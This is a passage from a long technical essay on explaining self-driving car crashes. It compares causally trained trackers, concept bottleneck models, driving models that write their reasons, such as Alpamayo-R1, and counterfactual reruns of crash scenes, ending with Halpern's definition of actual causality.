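Engineers could decide in advance what a network should represent and train it to work that way, instead of trying to name what it has learned after training. Thérien and Czarnecki (2022) propose this for the tracker in *Interpretable Deep Tracking*, a short paper from the University of Waterloo. The paper opens with a passenger who has been in a self-driving car crash and wants to know why it happened.

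Proponents of this view reject post hoc explanations as unreliable and unsuitable for use while the car is driving. They also reject replacing the network with a simpler model that people can read, because that would give up the benefits of end-to-end training. Their design keeps detection, tracking and forecasting in one jointly trained network, much like PnPNet, but adds a written causal model for each decision the tracker can make. Training pushes the network to respond as the causal model would, so that an investigator can use the causal model to explain what the network did.

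### Seven tracking decisions

When PnPNet finds no match for a track, its output doesn't give a reason. Thérien and Czarnecki divide tracking into seven decisions, each with its own rule:

| Decision | Concerns | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance match | A track and a detection | They look alike |
| Box match | A track and a detection | Their boxes fit |
| Newborn track | A detection | It is valid but matches no track |
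| False positive detection | A detection | Neither its appearance nor its box is valid |
| Out-of-range track | A track | No matching detection, and too far away |
| Occluded track | A track | No matching detection, within range, and hidden |
| False positive track | A track | No matching detection, within range, and not hidden |

A small network scores each decision, and the Hungarian algorithm then selects exactly one for every track and every detection.

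When the van hides our pedestrian, the tracker should choose "occluded track" and keep her track. If it chooses "false positive track", it treats her as if she had never been there. An investigator could use a log of these decisions to see which had happened. The log would be useful even without the causal models, as another readable output of the kind recommended under the first view. The causal models are meant to explain how the network reached the decision.

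### Training on swapped features

The training method comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They call it interchange intervention training. Engineers first write a causal model C and choose which features of the network N should stand for each variable V in it. They call those features Π(V). Each training step then uses two inputs, A and B:

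1. The causal model and the network both process A, and the computer saves the value of V from one and the features Π(V) from the other.
2. Both process B, but with the values saved from A in place of their own.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its answer moves closer to the causal model's answer.

If IntInv(M, B, A, V) is the output of a model M for input B when V has its value from input A, the loss is

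L = Σ_(A,B) Loss( IntInv(C, B, A, V), IntInv(N, B, A, Π(V)) )

The error changes the weights that processed B and also the weights that computed the features taken from A.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate why this is necessary with a tiny network that should answer yes only if two statements are both true. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes

h₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂

h₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

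and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both statements are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose we want h₁ to stand for the first statement and h₂ for the second. In input A only the first statement is true, so h₁ is 0.45. In input B only the second is true, so h₂ is 0.5. If we process B with h₁ from A, the causal model has two true statements and outputs yes, but the network gets 0.95 and outputs no. Each of the network's two numbers depends slightly on the other statement, so it reaches correct outputs by a different procedure from the one we wrote down. It failed six of the 32 possible swaps. After one step of interchange intervention training, it passed all 32, and its outputs for ordinary inputs stayed the same.

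If the loss reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to describe how the network responds to these swaps, and Geiger and colleagues call it a faithful interpretation of the network. Another causal model might pass the same test. In practice the loss rarely gets that low, so they report the percentage of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree.

### The Civic and the truck

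Thérien and Czarnecki work through one example of such a swap. A self-driving car is on a street with two lanes in each direction. A Honda Civic and a U-Haul truck are following it side by side. The car's lidar detects both vehicles, and the only area the lidar can't see is behind the truck.

For each track, the causal model for "occluded track" predicts where the object's box should be now. It uses the object's last position, its forecast motion and the self-driving car's own movement. From the predicted box and the detector's output, it works out whether the track has a matching detection, whether the object is hidden and whether it is out of range. It then applies the rule

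occluded track = no matching detection AND hidden AND not out of range

Of the eight possible combinations, only this one gives yes. Both vehicles are in plain view, so the answer for each is no.

Let A be the Civic's track and B the truck's. In the causal model, engineers process the truck's track but replace its predicted box with the one saved from the Civic's track. In the network, they make the same replacement with the feature vector they have chosen to represent the predicted box. The rest of the network turns this vector into a single number, and a positive number means "occluded track".

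The swap changes where the truck is supposed to be, but the Civic's position is also in view, so the causal model's output is still no. Training therefore requires the network's number to stay negative. A network whose number was always negative would also pass this test.

A more informative swap needs a hidden vehicle. Suppose a motorcycle that the car has been tracking is now riding behind the truck:

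| Track | Predicted box | Hidden | Occluded track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Its own | No | No |
| Truck | The Civic's | No | No |
| Motorcycle | Its own | Yes | Yes |
| Motorcycle | The Civic's | No | No |

With the Civic's box, the motorcycle's track is no longer in the hidden area, so the causal model's answer changes from yes to no. The network's number must change from positive to negative. If it stays positive, the network is relying on something other than the features meant to represent the box, and the loss increases.

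The reverse swap, which gives the Civic's track the motorcycle's box, exposes a gap in the description. The box is now hidden and fits no detection, which suggests that the track has no match. But the track still looks like the Civic that the detector found, which suggests that it has one. Thérien and Czarnecki mention both ways of establishing a match but don't say which takes precedence when they conflict. Engineers would have to decide this before training, because the causal model supplies the answers that the network learns from.

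*Interpretable Deep Tracking* proposes a design but reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well such a tracker would follow real traffic or how often it would agree with its causal models.

### What the training method has achieved elsewhere

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks. In one, a network is given four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the others it must name. If the top-left digit is a 5, for example, the network must name the bottom-left digit. The test put certain digits in positions where they had never appeared in training.

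| Training | Correct on new combinations | Agrees with causal model after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Standard, plus predicting each digit | 0% | 20.5% |
| Extra examples made by swapping parts of images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, plus predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The second row matters for the first view because Geiger and colleagues trained that network to make each digit readable from its internal features, much as UniAD's training makes boxes readable. That training did not make the network use the digits as the causal model does, or help it with new combinations.

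The success depended on two choices. First, Geiger and colleagues also swapped features between different positions in the grid, for instance putting the top-right digit's features in the bottom-left position. Without those extra swaps, the network got only 0.09% of the new combinations right. Second, they had to choose carefully which features represented the digits, because features close to the network's output didn't work.

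In another task, a network had to follow written commands to reach an object in a grid. When the commands combined sizes and shapes in new ways, it got 66% right with interchange intervention training, compared with 42% with standard training. When the route required a new direction, it got 0.3% right, or 15% if it also learned to predict the intermediate variables. The causal model contained a correct procedure for every case, but training did not reliably get the network to follow that procedure in unfamiliar cases.

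The last task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. With more training examples alone, the network answered perfectly but often disagreed with the causal model after swaps. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and agreement with the causal model close to 100%. So an investigator can't infer from good test scores alone that a tracker follows its stated procedure, and would also need the swap results.

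Other researchers have since used the method for different purposes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, and notes that the results can depend on which parts of the network stand for which variables. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to explain classifiers that combine several kinds of input. But there seems to be no published test of it in a tracker or a driving system.

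*InterpBench* (2024) describes a stricter version, which also penalises the network if parts that stand for no variable affect the answer. It includes 85 small networks, trained to follow short computer programs until each one passed every swap in a separate set of examples. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the strict version to 30 further programs, 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. These programs were far simpler than tracking people through traffic, and their correct procedures were known exactly.

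### When the causal model is incomplete

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies the causal model in interchange intervention training. Thérien and Czarnecki accept that their causal model may be incomplete and could cause the network to make mistakes.

The San Francisco crash shows how this might happen, because the Nissan briefly carried the pedestrian on its bonnet. If a detector had returned one box covering both, the tracker would have assigned it to the Nissan's track and left hers without a detection. She was neither hidden nor out of range, so by the rules above, her track would be a false positive. The seven decisions don't include "carried by another object", so a network that followed them perfectly would delete her track while she was about to land in the road.

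The causal models also cover only the tracker, while an ordinary learned network forecasts each object's path. If the tracker kept track of our pedestrian behind the van but the forecaster wrongly predicted that she would stay on the pavement, the explanation would cover the correct tracking decision but not the forecasting error.

Thérien and Czarnecki note that the tracker's Hungarian algorithm won't necessarily give each track the decision the network scored highest, since matching one pair affects the others. The causal models explain only the scores, so an investigator would need to log both the scores and the final choice.

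### When the network is wrong

Thérien and Czarnecki also admit that their explanations are valid only if the network is correct. This is the most serious limitation for crash investigations, because the network was often wrong in a crash.

The limit comes from how Thérien and Czarnecki write the causal models. The detector sometimes misplaces a box or misses an object, so a causal model that used its output directly would sometimes be wrong. They therefore assume imaginary "oracles" that correct the detector's errors. During training, human labels provide the corrected values. The network has no labels on the road, so it has to learn its own way of handling bad detections. The causal model has only an "oracle" at that step, so it doesn't describe what the network does, even though the crash may have begun there.

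For example, the causal model's explanation for an appearance match is that the detection looks like the track. If the tracker confuses our pedestrian with a cyclist, the investigator learns that the two looked alike to the network, but not which features made them look alike.

Thérien and Czarnecki also cannot guarantee that the network follows its causal models. They suggest measuring how often it does on test recordings, but acknowledge that the result may not carry over to the road. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) classes the swaps as a weaker check than setting features to arbitrary values, because swaps use only values that the network produces for some input. If no test recording contains a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the swaps never use the features that such a person would produce.

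In reply, Thérien and Czarnecki propose using disagreement between the network and its causal model as a warning. They would train probes, small models that read a variable such as "hidden" from the network's features. The car would feed these values into the causal model's rule while driving. If the rule's decision differed from the network's, the car could treat the network as uncertain and drive more cautiously.

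Suppose the tracker wrongly classifies the track of our pedestrian behind the van as a false positive. The probes show that she has no matching detection, is hidden and is within range. Given those values, the rule's answer is "occluded track". This differs from the tracker's answer, which reveals the mistake, perhaps a second before she steps out.

But suppose the network has misjudged the area hidden by the van, and the probe for "hidden" gives "no". The rule then also gives "false positive track", so the network and the causal model agree on a wrong answer and there is no warning. The method can detect when a network departs from its procedure, but not when it follows the procedure with a wrong value.

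False alarms could be a problem too. If the probes caused a false disagreement in one of every 1,000 decisions, a car tracking 30 objects ten times a second would get a false alarm about every three seconds. The car couldn't slow down each time. Thérien and Czarnecki don't estimate the rate, and without an experiment nobody can say whether the warnings would be useful.

The comparison could be more helpful after a crash, because people can then label the recording. They can establish that the pedestrian was hidden and enter that value into the causal model. They could then compare the correct values with the probes' values step by step and find that "hidden" was the first to be wrong. In that case the causal model shows what the tracker should have done, even though it no longer describes what the tracker did. This is close to the detailed error reports that Thérien and Czarnecki hope for.

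The probes also need checking, because the network may not use everything a probe can read from its features, a criticism Geiger and colleagues make of probes in general. An investigator could test this with another swap, replacing the pedestrian's features with those of a clearly hidden track and seeing whether the tracker now kept her. If it did, that would be good evidence that those features controlled the decision in this crash, whatever the average agreement on test recordings.

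### Concept bottlenecks

Another way to build reasons into a network is to make all the information pass through variables with names. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model as having two parts. One, g, turns the input x into scores for a list of concepts, such as "pedestrian ahead". The other, f, calculates the output from those scores:

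ŷ = f(g(x))

An investigator can read the scores, change one and see what f outputs. A concept bottleneck is supposed to close the other routes through the network, which interchange intervention training leaves open unless engineers use the strict version. But f may itself be a large network, so a concept bottleneck doesn't necessarily include a readable rule like the one for occluded tracks.

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built a driving model around 643 short scene descriptions, some from human annotators and some from the language model GPT-3.5. An existing network scored how well each camera image fitted each description. Another network used these scores over time to predict a human driver's steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

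They compared this with networks that used ordinary image features, on highway recordings and on city recordings from nuScenes. The table shows the average errors, with distances in metres:

| Input to the prediction | Highway steering | Highway distance | City steering | City distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features (ResNet) | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| Image features (CLIP) | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
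| Image features (ResNet, earlier predictor) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 concepts chosen at random | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the performance competitive, which seems fair for distance. But for highway steering, even the smaller set of concepts had nine times the error of the best image features. The city results are also uncertain, because a tenth of 250 scenes leaves only about 25 for testing. The 100-concept set was the best of five sizes they tried, so some of its advantage may be luck.

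People also judged whether the three most frequent concepts in a clip were correct. In individual reviews, all three were correct for 23% of the city clips and 19% of the highway clips, and none was correct for 9% of the city clips and 15% of the highway clips. This tests whether the concepts describe the scene, not whether they determined the prediction. Much of the prediction may not depend on the concepts, because the second network also receives the recent speed, steering angle and distance directly. If the vehicle ahead was 20 metres away a quarter of a second ago, it is probably still about 20 metres away, so the model could predict the distance well even if its concepts were wrong.

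Closing these side routes may still not be enough. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that standard training requires each variable to contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. Suppose any value above 0 means "pedestrian ahead". The network could use 2.1 for an adult and 2.9 for a child, and f could learn to brake harder at 2.9. The log would show "pedestrian ahead" both times, without the reason for the difference in braking. An investigator who changed the value from 2.9 to 2.1 would mean to leave the concept unchanged, but f would brake as if the child were an adult.

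Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual losses for the output and the concepts:

L = L_output + β·L_concept + γ·(z − target)²

Here z is the variable's value, and β and γ are the weights on the added terms. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pushes 2.1 and 2.9 towards the same value, which leaves the variable less room to encode anything else. If the car should brake harder for children, engineers would then have to add "child" as a separate concept.

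### A concept bottleneck on a real car

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) put a related design, CW-Net, into one of Motional's self-driving cars, and Nature published the work in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers inserted a module into the middle of an existing planner. The module predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must use to choose the car's path. They trained it on 130 million labelled examples.

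On a private track, the car kept stopping for a cyclist. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit him, and a separate emergency braking procedure had stopped the car. A good log would have shown both the path and the braking, but CW-Net's concepts also showed that the planner had not recognised a cyclist nearby. The safety driver had assumed, plausibly but wrongly, that the planner had noticed him. Someone who relied on that explanation might have trusted the car where no emergency braking was available.

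In the track tests and in online studies with scenes from Las Vegas, people who saw CW-Net's explanations predicted the car's behaviour better. That is useful to a safety driver, but an explanation could also improve predictions if it merely correlated with the behaviour. The main argument that CW-Net's explanations are faithful is that its design makes the planner use the concepts. Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner, so its explanations apply primarily to the modified planner. To use them to explain a crash involving the original planner, an investigator would need evidence that both planners made the same choice for the same reason.

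MIT News reports that the module did not change how well the car drove, and that the large training set lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. When it gets a concept wrong, the explanation can still be faithful if the planner acted on the mistake. For example, if CW-Net output "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road and the planner braked because of that output, the mistaken concept would be the true reason for the braking.

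### Concepts that nobody listed

Every concept bottleneck depends on its list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests the effect of an incomplete list, using computer-generated robots whose features the researchers control. They left the shape of the robots' feet off the list, although the models needed it for the right answer. Some of the models can pass information from the image around the listed concepts, so they could have recovered the shape. None of them did better than an ordinary network, even when the researchers corrected the listed concepts perfectly. One of the models represented the foot shape, but in a form it couldn't use for new types of robot.

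The study also found that correcting a concept to see whether it mattered can mislead. In one kind of model, ProbCBM, the correction replaces the concept's features with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If the model can't recognise the concept in images, the two vectors are almost identical, so the correction has hardly any effect. Suppose a car hit a person whom its network could not recognise as a pedestrian. An investigator might change "pedestrian" from absent to present, see the car drive on and conclude that failing to recognise her had made no difference. But the car would have driven on because the network had never learned what difference a pedestrian should make.

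*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) also criticises concept bottlenecks for failing to model inputs that change over time, and *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* says that most corrections affect only the current prediction. The latter proposes a model that carries a corrected concept forward through the rest of the forecast, and a tracker would need to do something similar. If an investigator corrected the value of "hidden" for our pedestrian at one second before the crash, the correction would have to persist through the next ten updates of her track for the investigator to find out whether the car would have braked.

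## Fourth view: have the car state its reasons in language

The fourth view is that engineers should train the driving model to write a reason for each action, and that the car should save these reasons with the rest of the crash record. Ordinary language isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, as a concept bottleneck is. A model that can write "slowing for the cyclist" could in principle also write "stopping because a person is falling from the car in the next lane".

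When a car states its reasons in language, anyone can read them, including a judge or an injured person's family. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* argues that regulators and courts will want to know why a car acted as it did, and that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which develops the Alpamayo driving models, claims in its guide to the largest of them that having the reason next to the path helps developers work out whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in generating the path.

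Sentences also take up far less space than a network's internal features. A short reason is about 200 bytes, so saving ten a second would use about 7 megabytes an hour.

### Whether the words can influence the path

The simplest design adds a narrator, a separate network that describes what the car is doing and why. Narrators usually learn from human explanations, and a common source is BDD-X. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as containing 26,228 annotations for about 77 hours of driving, which crowd workers wrote after the event. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives ADAPT as an example of a model that turns driving video into descriptions and explanations. A narrator's words can't influence the car's path, because the driving network never receives them.

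Other models answer questions about the scene. DriveLM, a data set for training them, has about 1.6 million questions and answers linked in graphs, so that a question about what is in the scene can lead to one about what the car should do. If a planner receives the answers, they can influence the path. Wayve has built models with and without such a link. Its LINGO-1 (2023) commented on driving and answered questions but did not drive. LINGO-2 (2024) also produced driving actions, which people could change with written instructions. But an answer that either model gives an investigator after a crash can't have influenced the path the car took.

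A third group of models write their reasoning before they produce the path. Waymo's research model EMMA (2024) can do this, writing even the coordinates of the path as text. NVIDIA's model Alpamayo-R1, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes, also writes its reason first. The probability of getting a particular reason and path is then

P(words, path | scene) = P(words | scene) · P(path | scene, words)

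For a narrator that describes a path the car has already chosen, it is

P(words, path | scene) = P(path | scene) · P(words | scene, path)

The words affect the choice of path only in the first equation. But both designs could produce the same pairs of sentences and paths equally often, so an investigator can't tell from a log of matching reasons and actions whether the words had any effect. The investigator has to know how the engineers connected the parts.

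Even in Alpamayo, the words are only one influence on the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the module that generates the path attends to the camera images, the car's recent movement and the reasoning. The reasoning could in principle have no effect on the path. The module also receives more than the text of the reasoning. It gets the feature vectors that the language model computed while writing each word, and those vectors may contain information that the text leaves out.

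### How NVIDIA labelled the reasons

Engineers need examples to train a model to give reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier collections for advising caution without naming a decision, for mentioning irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and for explaining an action by something that happened later in the video. NVIDIA therefore created a stricter format called Chain of Causation.

Each example centres on a moment when the driver is about to do something, usually half a second before the car starts to slow or turn. Annotators then work in two steps:

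1. They watch only the two seconds before that moment and list anything that might matter, such as a cyclist ahead or a red light.
2. They watch the following six seconds, discard the example if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list. The list has seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. They then write a sentence that explains the decision using only the causes from the first step, plus the route or traffic rules where these apply.

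The rules favour the most immediate cause. If a driver stops behind another car at a red light, the label should mention the car in front instead of the light. This keeps the sentences short, but it also trains the model to omit earlier causes, which an investigator may want to know.

Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels in the data set, which contains 700,000 video segments. They followed a similar procedure, with the car's path as an extra input, and people verified roughly a tenth of the total. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the automatic labels with true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time. By GPT-5's grading, labels in this format scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form explanations.

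The two-step procedure prevents a label from citing an event that hadn't happened yet, but the annotator still knows what the driver did when choosing the reason. Suppose a driver slows down to read a house number while a cyclist happens to be ahead. The annotator will probably write that the driver slowed for the cyclist. That label would be wrong, even though it is plausible and meets all of NVIDIA's rules.

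### Reasons from the people who were driving

Another way to get explanations is to ask the driver, as Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues did for *NARRATE*. They recorded 35 experienced drivers, five of them driving instructors, on a 14.5-kilometre route through Brisbane, and collected explanations for 2,050 events. A researcher in the front seat asked for reasons only when the driver had finished a manoeuvre and it was safe to ask. After the drive, participants watched 15-second clips of events that still needed explaining. They described what they had done, why, what they had noticed and what might otherwise have happened. If a driver had not done something that seemed called for, the researchers asked why.

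An onlooker can miss reasons that a driver knows. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues illustrate their labels with the example of a driver who slows for an amber light because a car close behind might not stop in time. BDD-X has video from only one camera, so someone describing that scene from the video would probably mention the light and miss the car behind.

About 70% of the drivers' explanations included this kind of anticipation, whether the drivers gave them during the drive or afterwards. That number is uncertain because one annotator labelled most of the data alone. On a sample that three people labelled, this annotator found anticipation in 72% of explanations, another in 60% and the third in only 13%.

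Drivers can also be wrong about their own reasons, especially after watching a recording that may show them things they missed at the time. In 861 of the events, the researchers postponed discussion because talking would have been unsafe or impractical, and they got an explanation during the drive for only 13% of these. The explanations for the events most like a crash therefore probably come from memory.

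*NARRATE* is still a better source than onlookers for how people explain their driving. But a network trained on it would learn to produce the explanations a good driver gives, whether or not they described what caused the network's own actions.

### Training the reason and the path to agree

Alpamayo-R1 starts from a vision-language model that can describe images. NVIDIA first trains it to predict paths from recordings of human driving. It then trains the model on the Chain of Causation labels to reproduce both the written reason and the human driver's path.

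Imitation alone does not make them agree. In one example from *Alpamayo-R1*, the model wrote that the car should stop at a junction and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued. NVIDIA therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several reasons and paths for the same scene and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

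- Another AI model compares the written reason with the label and gives it a score from 0 to 5.
- A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the manoeuvre in the written reason. If both speed and steering match, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- The path loses points for straying from the human driver's path, hitting something or moving jerkily.

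The second part rewards consistency. Suppose the model generates the following for a scene with a cyclist and a parked van:

| Written reason | Path | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing for the cyclist | Slows | 1 |
| Slowing for the cyclist | Keeps its speed | 0 |
| Slowing for the parked van | Slows | 1 |

The program checks "slowing" but not "for the cyclist". The AI grader checks that phrase, but only against the label, which is an outsider's view of why a human driver slowed down. Neither reward tests whether the cyclist made this network slow down.

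NVIDIA tested different combinations of rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters. "Path error" in the table is the average distance from the human driver's path:

| Rewards used | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Consistency (0 to 1) | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
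| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the stated reasons, the reasons improved by nearly half but matched the car's actions less often. This is a problem for anyone who plans to judge explanations by how sensible they sound. Adding the consistency reward fixed much of the mismatch and made the paths more accurate.

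With all the rewards, consistency was 0.83. If that is the average of the ones and zeros, about one reason in six described a different manoeuvre from the one in the path or was too unclear for the program to match. A crash could easily be one of these cases, since something has usually gone wrong, but the mismatch would at least be visible in the log.

### Whether writing reasons improves the driving

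NVIDIA reports that having the car state its reasons improves its driving, though some of the gains are small. This matters because few companies would use reasons if they made the car drive worse. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted paths was off by an average of 0.994 metres when the model had trained on paths alone and 0.868 metres when it also wrote reasons. A version that wrote only the manoeuvre was off by 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement came from naming the manoeuvre rather than explaining it.

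NVIDIA also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The car left the road in 11% of them with reasoning and 17% without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points. The average distance between failures rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA excluded close encounters that weren't the car's fault, reasoning hardly changed the distance (0.86 against 0.87). Reasoning seems to have helped the car stay on the road, but these results are weak evidence that it helped the car avoid other road users.

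Better driving also doesn't prove that the words changed the path in any particular scene. Training on reasons may have improved the features that both the words and the path depend on. Checking for this requires independent tests, such as those in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026).

Writing the reason takes time. On a powerful graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, and 70 of those went to generating a reason of about 40 word fragments.

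### "Slowing for the cyclist"

Imagine that a car with a model like this hits our pedestrian as she steps out from behind the parked van, while a cyclist is riding ahead. The car saved the following:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Written reason | Planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 40 km/h | Keeping speed, the lane is clear | Straight on |
| 2.0 | 40 km/h | Slowing for the cyclist | Straight on, braking gently |
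| 1.0 | 36 km/h | Slowing for the cyclist | Straight on, braking gently |
| 0.3 | 33 km/h | Stopping for the pedestrian | Straight on, braking hard |
| 0 | 29 km/h | | |

The sentence "slowing for the cyclist" helps with some of an investigator's six questions:

| Question | What the sentence contributes |
|---|---|
| What did the sensors record? | Nothing |
| What did the system take the objects to be? | It recognised a cyclist, though the sentence doesn't give a position |
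| What did it expect them to do? | Nothing definite |
| What did it choose to do? | Slow down, but not by how much |
| Why did it choose that? | A possible reason for slowing, but none for not stopping |
| What change would have avoided the crash? | Nothing |

The sentence doesn't mention the pedestrian. The model may not have detected her, or it may have detected her and predicted that she would wait. It may also have left her out because NVIDIA's labels include only the causes that directly influenced the decision. With UniAD, an investigator could look up her track and forecast. Alpamayo-R1 turns images into words and a path without producing a list of tracks, so the sentence may be the only readable sign of what it detected.

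The investigator mainly wants to know why the car did not brake hard earlier. The model's written explanation covers only what it did. The "why not" questions in *NARRATE* would be useful here, but nothing would prompt a driving model to generate one about a pedestrian it had overlooked.

The model's stated reasons are still good leads. They first mention the pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. If the video shows her in plain view 1.2 seconds before impact, the investigator has to explain a 0.9-second delay. If the video shows no cyclist, the model must have written about something that wasn't there. If the model had written "stopping for the pedestrian" while planning to keep its speed, engineers would know to examine the step between the words and the planned path.

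### Whether the reason will be in the record

None of the crash investigations described earlier relied on a reason the car had written. The closest was the Waymo car's question about the school bus in Austin, which at least recorded what the car was unsure about.

The Alpamayo models have mostly been tools for developers. In January, IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) described them as teacher models for training smaller ones, not for running in a car. NVIDIA had driven a test car through city streets with Alpamayo-R1 and reported that nobody had to intervene, but it did not say how far the car drove. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a much larger model, released in August with 34 billion parameters and trained on about 3.7 million written reasons, and suggests using it in the cloud. On NVIDIA's own test, the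 model's reasons scored 0.433, while those of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. NVIDIA's guide to the model gives no figure for how often its reasons match its paths.

A version for the car followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has only 2 billion parameters and saves time by writing a reason only when it needs one. This could be a serious drawback in a crash investigation, because a model that overlooks a pedestrian may treat the scene as routine and write no reason for the moment investigators need to explain.

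Carmakers would also have to save the sentences as the model writes them. In NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super, the model picks its words partly at random, so running it again on the same images could produce a different reason unless the random choices were also the same.

If the car saved no reasons for its actions, investigators could give its recordings to a larger model. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends Alpamayo 2 Super for evaluating the smaller models that run in cars. But the larger model would explain its own choice, not the car's. If it wrote "stopping for the pedestrian" where the car had driven on, investigators would learn that the images contained enough information to stop, but not why the car's model had failed to use it.

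## Fifth view: rerun the crash and change the scene

On the fifth view, the most direct way to find out what caused a crash is to rerun it on the car's own software, change something in the scene and see whether the car still crashes. Investigators wouldn't need a written reason from the car or a name for any of its internal features.

In this approach, investigators control the driving system's inputs and observe what the car does without looking inside the system, so the method works for a cascade, for UniAD or for a network with no readable outputs. It also tests possible causes by changing them, rather than relying on someone's judgment of which sounds plausible. For example, the Waseda researchers could have rerun their scene with a dry road under the same sunset. If the car had still not started, the wet road's reflection could not have been the whole explanation. Rerunning a crash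 can also show what would have prevented it.

In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated car that stopped without warning in a roundabout. When they deleted a red truck ahead and reran the scene, the car drove on. A network in the car estimated the probability that it should brake, and the truck had raised this estimate from nearly zero to about 0.2, above the software's braking threshold of 0.1. Feng and colleagues then put the truck back and changed the software's settings. Raising the threshold to 0.5 got the car through the roundabout, while raising the car's speed limit made no difference.

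Deleting the truck identified it as the trigger without anyone looking inside the network. It is less clear that the new threshold is a repair, because a car that ignores a braking probability of 0.4 may also ignore some real red lights. Baidu's Apollo driving software also has more than 1,100 settings, so finding the right one to change can take a long time. Feng and colleagues narrow the search by comparing the messages between modules in runs with and without the crash and looking for the first module whose messages differ. That step needs separate modules, so it would help less with an end-to-end driving model.

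### When removing one cause changes nothing

Deleting the truck applies the "but for" test that lawyers use, in which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a parked van and a lorry behind it both hide our pedestrian until she steps out. If we delete either one, the other still hides her and the car still hits her, so by this test neither vehicle caused the crash.

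Philosophers call this overdetermination. The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another can, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out.

The theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events, tries to handle both. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, takes one or more variables X with actual values x, and calls X = x a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

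1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. φ would not have happened if X had had some other values x′ while a set W of other variables (which can be empty) kept its actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

In our example, either the van or the lorry is enough to hide the pedestrian. Removing only the van leaves the pedestrian hidden, whatever else we hold fixed, but removing both vehicles reveals the pedestrian. The van and the lorry together are therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". Under two earlier versions of the definition, each vehicle would be a cause, because those versions allow us to remove the lorry before testing the van.

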